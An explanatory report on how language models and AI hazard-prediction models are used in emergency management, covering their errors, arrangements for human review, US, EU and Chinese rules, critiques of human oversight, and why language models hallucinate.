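# AI errors in emergency management and the role of human review

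## Emergency agencies and the two kinds of AI tools they use

Emergency management is the public work of preparing for, responding to and recovering from disasters. In the United States, county and city offices, state agencies and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) do this work. Civil protection authorities do much the same in other countries. National weather services supply most of the forecasts these agencies use. Some of these organizations now use two kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) tools that have little in common. Language models draft plans, alerts and translations, while hazard-prediction models forecast or detect floods, storms, fires and earthquakes. Both kinds make errors, and agencies rely on people to catch them before they do harm.

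Before a disaster, an emergency management office writes plans, runs exercises, applies for grants and teaches the public what to do. During the disaster, it works out what is happening and where (called situational awareness), warns people, opens shelters and coordinates the fire service, police, hospitals and utilities. Afterwards, it surveys the damage, helps residents and local governments claim aid, and writes up what went wrong.

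The policy programme Aspen Digital held workshops and interviews with 49 people from 37 organisations between December 2025 and March 2026. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) reports that emergency managers most often named warning, planning and coordination as critical, and situational awareness as the most persistent difficulty. It also cites survey data showing that more than half of local agencies have at most one full-time employee and nearly a quarter have no dedicated staff. In an office that small, the person who asks an AI tool for output is often also the person who would check it.

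### From river gauge to phone alert

In the United States, a flood warning starts with a river gauge, usually run by the US Geological Survey, that measures the water level about every 15 minutes and transmits the readings by satellite. Hydrologists at a regional River Forecast Center, part of the National Weather Service, combine those readings with measured and predicted rainfall in a model that computes how high the river will rise and when. The hydrologist on duty decides whether to accept the model's forecast or adjust it. A forecaster at the local Weather Service office then decides whether to issue a flood watch, which means flooding is possible, or a flood warning, which means it is imminent or under way.

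The county emergency manager considers the warning alongside local knowledge, such as which underpass floods first and which nursing home needs buses, and recommends closing roads or evacuating a district. Depending on state law, the power to order an evacuation usually rests with an elected mayor, county executive or governor. Someone authorised by the county then writes the phone alert, marks the target area on a map and sends the alert. The message goes to FEMA's Integrated Public Alert and Warning System, which checks the sender's credentials and the message's format, and then to mobile carriers, whose towers broadcast it. Neither FEMA nor the carriers check whether the message is true. For the most dangerous flash floods, the Weather Service triggers the phone alert itself without waiting for the county. Residents who read the alert then decide whether to act on it.

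AI tools can be used at either end of this chain. A hazard-prediction model can produce or improve the hydrologist's forecast, and a language model can draft, shorten or translate the county's alert. On forecasting, the overview *Artificial intelligence* from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations' weather agency, says that human experts remain responsible for evaluating AI outputs and that national services must stay the authoritative source of public warnings.

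### What the tools do

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write by predicting what comes next. Many products also make images. Emergency offices use them mostly for paperwork and public communication. In StateScoop's *Aspen Digital initiative aims to bring practical AI tools to emergency management*, Jeremy Greenberg of Aspen Digital, a former head of FEMA's Response Operations Division, described assistants that draft plans, review grants and support training exercises. Bittle (2026) reports in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* that public messages attract at least as much interest, because emergency managers tend to write in jargon and leave out things residents need to know.

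Practitioners and experts would like to use AI for much more than this. AIDE's *AI for Disasters + Emergencies* (2026), the summary report of an initiative by the Markle Foundation with Aspen Digital and the research organisation RAND, lists 40 uses they would like to see, from translation to matching supplies with needs. *Large language model applications in disaster management* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reviews 70 studies in which language models sorted social media posts, extracted facts about an unfolding event or estimated its severity. The review covers what researchers have tried and gives little indication of what county offices do day to day.

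A hazard-prediction model uses data to estimate whether, where or how severely a hazard is striking or will strike. Older weather models are physics-based and forecast by solving physical equations. AI models instead learn patterns from decades of observations and from the output of physics-based models. Training them takes a great deal of data and computing, but they often need far less computing to run than physics-based models do. Several are in daily use. WMO names the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, along with systems at the national services of Germany, Canada and the United States. StateScoop reports that AI systems in California detect new wildfires in infrared imagery, and that others in North Carolina analyse stream-gauge data to forecast where floodwater may travel.

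Many AI tools for nowcasting (forecasting the next few minutes or hours) are still in testing or pilots. Forecasters in Malawi are also testing a Norwegian AI model called Bris by comparing its forecasts with their existing ones.

### How widely agencies use them in 2026

*AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, a RAND study by Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026), counted 1,179 AI products, from 717 companies, with some potential use in the field. More than 40 percent are general-purpose tools not designed for emergencies. Most need an internet connection, which may fail in a disaster. Fewer than 1 percent are described by their companies as meeting either of the two main standards for AI governance, so an agency that wants assurance about a tool has to do much of the checking itself.

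Jensen and colleagues take their adoption figures from a survey that Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, ran with FEMA and the professional associations. The survey asked offices about their access to AI of any kind.

| Share of surveyed offices reporting | Local | State |
|---|---|---|
| Any access to AI, in-house or elsewhere | 23% | 58% |
| An in-house AI resource | 11% | 11% |
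| No access and no way to obtain it | 37% | 25% |
| Unsure whether they have access | 22% | 17% |

Local offices that serve more than 500,000 people were over twice as likely to report access as those that serve fewer than 50,000. The sample is respectable but dated. More than 1,600 state and local directors took part, according to Inside Climate News in *As Trump Shrinks FEMA, State and Local Emergency Managers Say They're Barely Getting By*. Argonne National Laboratory's *Emergency Management Organizational Structures, Staffing, and Capacity Study* records that the state and local surveys ran from August 2024 to March 2025. In August 2026 Jensen and colleagues still called this the most current information available, but warned that access and use may have grown since.

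Access to AI tools also doesn't reliably show whether agencies use them. In a separate survey from about the same time, by Deloitte (2025) and the National Emergency Management Association, 79 percent of state agencies wanted AI or machine learning but were not using it. The survey drew 42 responses from 55 state and territory agencies, so 79 percent is about 33 agencies if every respondent answered the question.

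More recent accounts suggest considerable AI use that offices would not report. Bittle writes that most emergency management agencies do not permit staff to use generative AI, but that Laura Myers, who directs the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety, and most other experts think its use is already pervasive in state and local departments. Some participants in the AIDE workshops described colleagues who use personal language-model accounts and enter only public information, because their organisation's guidance is unclear. Money and purchasing rules probably explain part of this. *Investigating the Role of AI in Emergency Management* (Foubert, Park and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 32 professionals, describes commercial products for the field as extremely costly and narrow. A chatbot subscription requires only a credit card, while an agency's purchases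 must go through government procurement. Official adoption therefore appears low and more common in large offices, while unofficial use appears common, though its extent can only be guessed at.

A newer figure is available for emergency call centres, which are separate from emergency management offices. In *Survey*, Carey (2026) reports that 42 percent of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. That total includes centres that are only considering a product as well as those that rely on one. Westcomm Regional Dispatch in Massachusetts has committed to using AI and is phasing it in, with multilingual support, for non-emergency calls, according to Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026).

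None of these surveys measures the use of hazard-prediction models well. A county with no AI of its own still acts on Weather Service forecasts, which an AI model may have helped produce.

### The vocabulary of errors

A hallucination is generated content that is fluent and plausible but false or unsupported by the model's source material. In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias struck the Gulf Coast, a county emergency manager in Alabama asked a chatbot for a graphic of where a "sting jet", a band of very strong wind, might threaten the coast, and published the result. Bittle attributes the story to Myers, who heard it from a meteorologist. The manager wanted local officials and organisations to focus on the county's risk, and the graphic served that purpose, but its meteorology was wrong. Language models produce hallucinations because they generate what is likely to come next, which is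 often but not always true.

Forecasts go wrong in other ways, through misses and false alarms. A miss is a hazard that occurs without having been predicted or detected, such as a flood in a district that received no warning. A false alarm is a prediction or detection of a hazard that does not occur, as when a district is evacuated but the river stays in its banks. Models miss or misjudge events partly because severe events are rare in their training data. There is also a trade-off between the two errors. If a forecaster issues warnings at a lower predicted river level, they will catch some floods they would otherwise have missed, but they will also raise more false alarms.

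A deterministic forecast gives a single value for each place and time, such as "The river will crest at 21 feet at midnight." A probabilistic forecast gives a range of outcomes with their probabilities, such as "There is a 30 percent chance that the river will pass 21 feet." Forecasters often get such probabilities from an ensemble, a set of model runs with slightly different starting conditions or settings. If 15 runs out of 50 put the river above 21 feet, the raw estimate is 30 percent.

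How far that estimate can be trusted depends on the model's calibration, which is how closely its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a model is well calibrated, floods follow about 30 percent of the forecasts that give a 30 percent chance of flooding. If floods follow 60 percent of them, the model understates the danger. A single 30 percent forecast can't show whether the model is well calibrated, because it is consistent with either outcome. Even a perfectly calibrated model can be useless for deciding when to evacuate, for example if it gives the same long-run average chance of flooding every day.

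### Three arrangements for review

An agency can have a person check an AI tool's output in one of three ways. Under approval, a person must read each output and agree to it before it goes out, as when a county manager reads a translated evacuation notice before sending it. Under supervision, the tool acts by default while a person watches and can intervene. For example, new river forecasts appear every hour unless the duty forecaster holds one back. Under audit, the tool acts alone and a person examines the results afterwards, as when seismologists go through a year of automatic earthquake alerts and count the false ones. Engineers often call approval "human in the loop" and supervision "human on the loop".

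In the strict sense, human review means that a person checks an AI output before anyone uses or sends it, and can change or stop it. Approval meets this definition, but supervision meets it only if the person supervising has time to notice a problem and act before the output takes effect. An audit does not meet it, though it can improve the tool for the next event.

A warning can pass through more than one arrangement for human review before it reaches a phone, for instance a supervised forecast followed by an approved alert. General principles rarely settle which arrangement an agency should choose. WMO wants experts to evaluate AI outputs, and Greenberg told StateScoop that people must still make the decisions. A forecaster could satisfy both by approving every map or by monitoring a screen of them.

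### What a person can check, and when

The basic difference between the two kinds of tool is that a person can usually check a generated sentence against a source right away, but can fully check a forecast only after the event. Suppose the county's alert reads: "River expected to crest at 21 feet by midnight. Leave the mill district now." If a language model drafted it, the emergency manager can open the Weather Service forecast and see within a minute whether the forecaster wrote 21 feet and midnight. But nobody can establish before midnight whether the river will reach 21 feet.

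A forecaster reviewing an AI model's output can confirm that the gauge is working, compare the output with a physics-based model's, and ask whether the result is physically plausible. Beyond that, the forecaster relies on the model's record of past accuracy. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), an evidence review by Europe's science academies for the European Commission, notes that weather predictions can be measured against an objective "ground truth", while questions about human behaviour or vulnerability are harder to score. However, a system that forecasts floods well in one river basin may fail in another where the hydrology, the sensors or the historical data differ.

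The contrast has exceptions on both sides. Detection is closer to text than to forecasting, because a dispatcher who gets a wildfire alert can check it by looking at the image or sending a crew while the fire is still small. Some generated text, however, has no source to check it against. If a language model writes in an evacuation plan that most residents will leave by the north road, it is making a forecast. Summaries have available sources, but their omissions are hard to check. When a model condenses 200 field reports into a page, a manager has to read all 200 to be sure that the page leaves out nothing important.

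## Three views on how much human review is needed

People who run or study emergency services disagree about how much human review AI outputs need. Some want a person to approve every output before anyone acts on it. Others would let certain systems act alone, because review delays help to people in danger or because reviewers make good predictions worse. A third group thinks people catch too few errors for review to count as a safeguard, and would rather decide beforehand whether an agency should use the tool at all.

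### A person should approve every output

Officials, unlike software, answer for their decisions. An evacuation order closes hospitals and puts frail people on the road, while a missing order can cost lives. Residents can vote out a mayor who gets this decision wrong, and a court can question the emergency manager. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Ethical Challenges in AI for Emergency Management*, observe that many AI systems are so opaque that it is hard to tell who is responsible when something goes wrong. Requiring a named official to approve each output makes clear in advance who is responsible.

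Some decisions, such as which district gets the last buses, also trade one group's safety against another's. SAPEA argues that officials should not refer such choices to an AI tool. Many of the values at stake are too abstract to formalise, a model cannot take part in the democratic debate that settles conflicts between them, and it is doubtful that it has a mandate to settle them.

Much of an emergency manager's local knowledge also comes from informal sources, such as residents' reports. It includes details like which households have no car and which culvert blocks first. Sensors record little of this, as SAPEA notes, so a model may recommend something unsuitable for the place. A manager who knows that the north road floods early can reject a draft evacuation plan that uses it in seconds.

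In *Keeping humans in the loop*, the emergency managers Kates and Martuscello add that people should stay involved because complex systems break in unexpected ways and many AI tools stop working without a network connection. People who work alongside a tool every day understand it well enough to notice its weaknesses, and they can still do the job by hand. Kates and Martuscello also think the public wants a person in charge, much as airline passengers still expect a captain on an aircraft that largely flies itself.

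Kates and Martuscello would still automate routine work such as data entry and report generation. The strictest version of their position requires human approval of every output, which is easier to defend for warnings and evacuation decisions than for paperwork.

### The rules in the United States, Europe and China

The main federal rule in the United States is memo M-25-21 from the White House budget office, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025). It binds federal agencies, including FEMA and the National Weather Service, but not states or counties. Its strictest requirements cover "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect rights or safety. The memo presumes that AI is high-impact if agencies base decisions on it in the safety-critical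 functions of emergency services, or if they use it for translation that directly informs an agency's decision. An official who thinks a tool falls outside the definition must document why.

Before an agency deploys high-impact AI, it must test the tool and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool reviews the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it. After deployment, the agency must monitor the tool, train its operators and provide human oversight "suitable" for the use. A person does not have to approve each output. A footnote gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm. It would not be practical to require a person to approve its activation, but the agency must still decide who oversees the mechanism and who is accountable for it.

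Under the memo, a tool can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision, so an agency can't avoid the testing requirement by adding a reviewer.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place or safely stop using the AI. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses. The Department of Energy had relabelled its two deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact, which exempted them. Homeland Security, which includes FEMA, and Commerce, which includes the Weather Service, were among the departments that had not posted an updated inventory.

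Homeland Security has since changed its inventory. FedScoop reports that the department's immigration enforcement agency moved a licence-plate reading tool back to pilot status, though the department had listed it as operational since September 2025. Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration.

A Homeland Security directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026). M-25-21 also allows waivers, but only for a specific application and after a written risk assessment. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, report it to the budget office and publish a summary. The directive requires waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, so those conditions presumably still protect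 the public where FEMA uses high-impact AI. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Wilkinson, "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." The critics in Wilkinson's article are worried about surveillance rather than disaster work, but the directive covers the whole department.

The European Union's AI Act is stricter about systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, set priorities for dispatch, or triage emergency patients. Annex III lists these among the high-risk uses, and Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they run. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override it, stop it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

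SAPEA reads Article 14 as ruling out fully autonomous decisions in these uses, even when time is short. But the article does not require a dispatcher to approve each recommendation, so supervision could satisfy it if the dispatcher has a real chance to intervene. SAPEA also notes that Annex III generally does not cover early-warning, situational-awareness or risk-prediction tools unless they directly affect dispatch or public benefits. EU law will therefore usually require more of software that ranks emergency calls than of a model that predicts urban flooding.

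These obligations do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), six days before the old deadline.

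Article 22 of China's Meteorology Law allows only official stations to publish weather forecasts and severe-weather warnings. Under Article 38, the weather authorities can order violators to stop, formally warn them and fine them up to 50,000 yuan.

They applied the law to an AI-written warning in July 2026. The Beijing News reporter 王 (2026) relays the account of the China Meteorological Administration's publicity centre in *乱发AI生成的暴雨预警，一平台被查处* ("Platform investigated for sending out AI-generated rainstorm warnings"). An unnamed public service platform had texted residents a "care reminder" about an extreme rainstorm, and members of the public complained. Investigators found that the platform had used AI to gather scattered information from the internet, generate the message and send it automatically, without ever checking with the local weather office. The message differed greatly from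 the official forecast.

The authorities summoned the platform's head of operations and ordered the platform to stop publishing weather information, delete what it had published, and, by a set date, explain the violation and commit to corrective measures. 王 mentions no fine and no specific harm, only the risk of needless panic and disruption to disaster preparations. The administration also warned that bloggers who had used AI weather models to post their own forecasts of Typhoon Bavi may have broken the same law. It told anyone who makes weather content with AI to check it against official data and to state which station issued the forecast and when.

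The case supports human review only in part. An employee who read the text before it went out would have seen a fluent, plausible rainstorm warning, and would have had to compare it with the local station's forecast to recognise the error. The two articles would apply equally to a warning written by a person, and neither prohibits an official station from issuing one written by AI.

None of these rules requires a person to approve every output. The American memo requires suitable oversight, the European Act requires that people be able to intervene, and the Chinese law requires an official issuer. Agencies that want a person to approve each alert have to write that into their own procedures.

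### Some systems should act alone

For some hazards, the value of a warning depends entirely on how much time it gives people to act. The US Geological Survey's ShakeAlert system issues earthquake alerts without waiting for a person to approve them, because strong shaking can arrive within seconds. The Weather Service applies a milder version of this reasoning to its phone alerts for the most dangerous flash floods. If campers in a canyon have 20 minutes to reach high ground, a five-minute review uses a quarter of their time.

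Review delays also build up in slower disasters. Suppose one employee has to approve alerts in six languages, a shelter list and a stream of damage summaries. The last item in the queue may wait for hours, and the employee will read it less carefully than the first. If the agency lets routine outputs go out unreviewed, its staff can concentrate on the few in which an error could kill someone.

A separate argument is that reviewers lower accuracy. The psychologist Paul Meehl made the classic case in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), a review of about 20 comparisons between professional judgement and statistical rules. The rules did at least as well as the professionals in nearly all of them. Green (2021) describes similar findings from more recent research on modern algorithms in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Algorithmic advice can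 improve people's predictions, but people usually depart from it in the wrong cases.

The errors that reviewers introduce matter more as models improve. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no flood predictions right. A reviewer who wrongly changes 4 percent of the correct predictions adds 38 errors, so the reviewer must fix more than 38 of the model's 50 mistakes to reduce the total number of errors. If the model gets 990 right, the same reviewer adds about 40 errors, so review makes the predictions worse even if the reviewer fixes all 10 of the model's mistakes.

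In general, let *p* be the share of outputs that are correct, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer fixes, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. Review raises accuracy only if

*c* × (1 − *p*) > *f* × *p*.

The formula gives all errors equal weight, which emergency managers cannot do. Correcting one forecast that missed a flood large enough to submerge a district may justify 40 needless changes to forecasts of minor floods.

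Meehl also described when a person should overrule the formula. If a rule predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Similar cases arise in emergencies. A levee may have failed an hour ago, or debris may have jammed a gauge, and the model has no data about either. Meehl's example supports defenders of approval, who have this kind of local knowledge in mind. But reviewers also overrule the model when they have no decisive information that it lacks. Hurricane forecasting offers a practical test, because researchers can score forecasters and AI models on the same storms.

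When an agency lets a system act alone, people still decide how strong the signal must be before an alert goes out, test the system on past events and audit its alerts afterwards. They work on the system's design instead of checking each output, so they have more time to think. The case for letting a system act alone is therefore strongest for a narrow prediction that someone can score, such as whether shaking will exceed a set level, and much weaker for a decision about whom to evacuate first.

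### Human review is too weak to rely on

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, instead concludes from the evidence that reviewers do badly that a government should not treat human supervision as a reason to adopt an algorithm if people cannot supervise it well.

Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Twenty of the 41 restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. Green objects that an agency can satisfy such a rule by having a person approve every decision. Another 14 stress that officials keep the discretion to overrule the algorithm, but officials often use that discretion badly. For example, judges in several American jurisdictions have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased detention.

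The remaining seven policies call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it precisely. Green finds three recurring elements in them: reviewers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, must understand how it works and must weigh all the relevant information themselves. Most officials in high-stakes settings already have the power to disagree. Explanations of an algorithm's output can increase people's trust in it even when the output is wrong, and automation bias persists after training and after explicit instructions to verify.

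These findings reflect a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". An agency usually adopts a system because it outperforms the staff in some respect, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. Green considers it harder to judge whether an algorithm's prediction is right than to make one's own. A forecaster in this position has to decide when to distrust a model that has usually been more accurate than they have.

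Green also argues that oversight policies legitimise flawed tools. Legislators who would never let an unreliable algorithm decide alone accept it once a person oversees it, although the person does little to make it reliable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence, reasoning that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because a score is useful only if it can change sentences, in which case it has to be good enough to do so.

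These policies also shift blame away from the people who chose the system. After a facial recognition error led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. But the department's leadership had chosen the system, and the chief had acknowledged that it was wrong 96 percent of the time.

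Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can take the moral and legal blame for a failure that the operator had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish's cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In both, public accounts focused on operator error, although the design of the automation had shaped what the operators could see and do.

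A county employee might approve a machine translation of an evacuation notice into a language they cannot read, and the translation might send residents towards a flood. The log would show who approved it, but not that the employee had no means of checking it or that the county had not paid for a translator. This weakens the accountability argument for approval, because the person who signed is the right one to hold responsible only if they could have caught the error.

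### Green's alternative

Green proposes "institutional oversight", which requires an agency to justify in writing that a tool suits the decision before adopting it. Green rejects both full automation and a general ban on algorithms, but considers some uses, such as police facial recognition, unacceptable however accurate the tool is. For other uses, Green sets out the options in a grid, and the choice depends on how much human discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is for that task.

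| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm is less trustworthy** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **Algorithm is more trustworthy** | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

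Green agrees with those who would let some systems act alone when it comes to the lower left cell, and even warns that too much human involvement there could make decisions worse. A well-tested earthquake detector seems to belong in that cell, but an evacuation order belongs in the right-hand column no matter how good the flood forecast is.

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also show that the combination works. Green suggests starting with cheap laboratory experiments on members of the public, then running experiments with the professionals who will use the tool, and monitoring the tool once it is in use. A county that wanted a language model to draft alerts could plant errors in practice drafts and count how many its duty officers found under time pressure. The county would then publish the results, and an elected body would vote on them. Cambridge, Massachusetts,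 has had a similar procedure for surveillance technology since 2018, with a public report, a public meeting and a city council decision.

M-25-21 already includes parts of this standard, such as testing before deployment, independent review within the agency and a signature from the official who accepts the risk. It does not expressly require evidence that reviewers catch the tool's errors, and it leaves approval to the agency itself. Offices with one employee or none would struggle to meet the full standard, so a state agency, FEMA or a professional association would have to run the trials for them.

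How far Green's argument applies to emergency management depends on the tool. Most of the evidence comes from courts, policing, welfare and laboratory prediction tasks, in which the reviewer has no correct answer to consult. A forecaster judging a flood prediction is in the same position, but an emergency manager reviewing a drafted alert can check it against the official forecast. Green also reports some encouraging exceptions. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors, and asking people for their own judgement before they see the algorithm's can improve the result. SAPEA found no evidence yet on what level of human control is adequate for different uses in crisis management.

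### Keeping language models out of life-safety work

Some critics would keep language technology out of life-or-death decisions, even if a person reviews its output. *In Seattle, 911 Uses “AI” to Process Your Calls* (Bender and Muldowney, 2026) responds to a Seattle Times investigation of software from the Danish company Corti. For two years, the software had monitored emergency calls and advised dispatchers whether a caller needed a rapid response, such as an ambulance, or could go to a nurse helpline. The city had not held a public review or told callers about the software.

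The objection comes from computational linguistics, Emily Bender's field. Automatic speech processing does not work equally well for everyone. It may do worse with regional and foreign accents, older speakers and people whose disabilities affect their speech. It also tends to work best when the speaker is calm, and few emergency callers are calm. Unless the city has tested the system on every kind of speaker who might call, it cannot know which callers the system will fail. The failures will probably affect people whose speech already puts them at a disadvantage. Bender and Muldowney want the city to disclose how it uses the tool and, ideally, to end the contract.

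The Seattle dispatchers keep the final decision, so this objection concerns a tool that already has human review. A dispatcher who hears a confident suggestion to use the nurse line may ask fewer questions of a caller who is hard to understand. But the article gives no error count and does not compare the dispatchers' decisions with and without the software. In an EU city, the same software would probably fall under the AI Act's entry on emergency calls, and the rules on testing and oversight would apply from December 2027.

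Hallucinations are a broader reason to keep language models out. SAPEA cites researchers who expect that the models will continue to hallucinate and that users will always have to check facts. Yuan and colleagues add that errors may do the most harm to vulnerable people, who often lack the means to detect or correct them. For example, a resident who reads only the translation of an alert cannot compare it with the English.

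Checking every statement in a drafted alert also uses up much of the time the model saved, but skimming the draft lets errors through. An agency could avoid this problem by having people write, check and translate messages before a disaster, then filling in only the place and the hour. SAPEA also warns that staff who rely heavily on language models may gradually lose the critical thinking and situational awareness they need to check the models' output.

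The case for excluding the model is weaker where the agency has no good alternative. Few agencies can prepare a message for every situation or find a translator for every language at night. If the choice is between an imperfect translation and none, excluding the model also puts people at risk.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether developers can remove the errors, and evidence could settle parts of it. If a language model could draft alerts that never departed from the forecast it was given, approving each draft would add little except delay, and the case for exclusion would be much weaker. If developers can't remove hallucinations, agencies have to plan for them indefinitely.

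For hazard-prediction models, which events a model gets wrong matters as much as how many. The argument for letting a model act alone relies on its accuracy across many events, most of them ordinary. A model could beat forecasters on 99 days and fail on the hundredth, when a record-breaking storm arrives. A person would then be most useful on the rarest days, though forecasters also have the least experience with those days.

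Some errors also do more harm than others. A false earthquake alert may send people under their desks for a minute, while a false evacuation order can force a hospital to evacuate. Agencies can tolerate many minor errors for the sake of speed. They have more reason to slow down when an error would be serious, unless the delay would do more harm than the error.

Sometimes the time available determines how much human review is possible. Nobody can usefully review an alert that has to arrive within seconds, but a recovery plan can wait a week for comments. Most flood and storm warnings fall somewhere in between, and the time available to review them depends partly on how the agency organises its staff.

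The benefits that defenders of approval hope for also depend on whether reviewers catch errors without spoiling correct outputs. If they do, approval justifies a delay whenever the agency has time for one. If they don't, approval reassures the public without protecting it, and the agency would do better to improve the tool, restrict its use or give it up. The answer may well differ between a duty officer who can check an alert against the official forecast and a forecaster who has to decide whether to believe a model.

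## Why language models state false things

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of text to predict how text continues. In post-training, developers adjust it to answer questions and follow instructions. Pretraining produces a model that will state some false things, known as hallucinations, and post-training only partly corrects this.

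### From predicted words to false statements

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, the software picks one according to those probabilities, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. If a resident asks a chatbot where the county's emergency shelter is, tokens that begin a street address get high probabilities after "The shelter is at", because addresses follow such phrases in the training text. If the training text contained the right address many times, that address gets most of the probability. Otherwise the probability spreads over many plausible addresses, and the software still picks one, producing a sentence as fluent as one with the right address.

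In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that language models make errors because they are fitted to the way language is distributed, whatever method they use to produce text. This explanation is more general than blaming word-by-word generation, in which a model has to finish any sentence it begins. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already shown that a model that predicts text well should hallucinate even under ideal conditions. The 2025 paper extends this result by comparing the task of generating a statement with the task of judging whether a statement is valid.

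Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. A language model can take this test if the examiner counts a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

generation error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − |*V*| / |*E*| − *δ*.

Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements and |*E*| is the number of plausible errors. Their ratio is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to statements above the threshold and their true share of the language. Pretraining tends to make *δ* small, because a model with a large *δ* could improve its predictions by rescaling its probabilities. When both terms are small,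 a model that misclassifies 15 percent of the statements on the test will generate at least about 30 percent false statements.

The factor of two comes from the design of the test, in which half the statements are errors. Each error therefore makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model generates any error it misjudges as valid with a probability above the threshold of 1/|*E*|, which is more than twice that share. When the model misjudges a valid statement as an error, it has given that statement too little probability, and in a calibrated model the missing probability has gone mostly to errors.

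### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn to tell valid statements from errors when there is a pattern to learn. Spelling has patterns, and models rarely misspell words. A person's birthday can't be worked out from other facts about them, so a model can only memorise it. Einstein's birthday appears in many documents, but a private citizen's may appear only once, in an obituary.

Kalai and colleagues show that the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text sets a minimum error rate for a model fresh from pretraining. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthday facts wrong. The reasoning draws on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a naturalist finds many species only once, many others are probably still unfound. Similarly, if many facts appear only once in the training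 text, many others probably do not appear at all.

Other errors occur because some training text is false and models reproduce it, or because a model is poorly suited to a task. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, although there is only one. The model receives the word as tokens such as "EEP" rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Better models can avoid errors like this one, but reasoning cannot produce a phone number that was never in the training text.

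The proof applies to calibrated models that have only been pretrained, so it does not show that finished products must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used a database of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. Developers can therefore reduce false statements by training a model to decline when it is likely to be wrong. This is difficult because most tests of language models penalise declining to answer.

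### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a 30 percent chance of answering a question correctly earns 0.3 points on average by guessing, so guessing is better than abstaining. If a wrong answer loses one point instead, guessing earns an average of 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4 points, so the model should abstain.

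Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in a test's instructions and deducting *t* / (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is greater than *t*.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Average score for a guess with a 30% chance of being right | Chance of being right above which guessing pays |
|---|---|---|
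| 0 | 0.3 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.4 | 50% |
| 3 | −1.8 | 75% |
| 9 | −6.0 | 90% |

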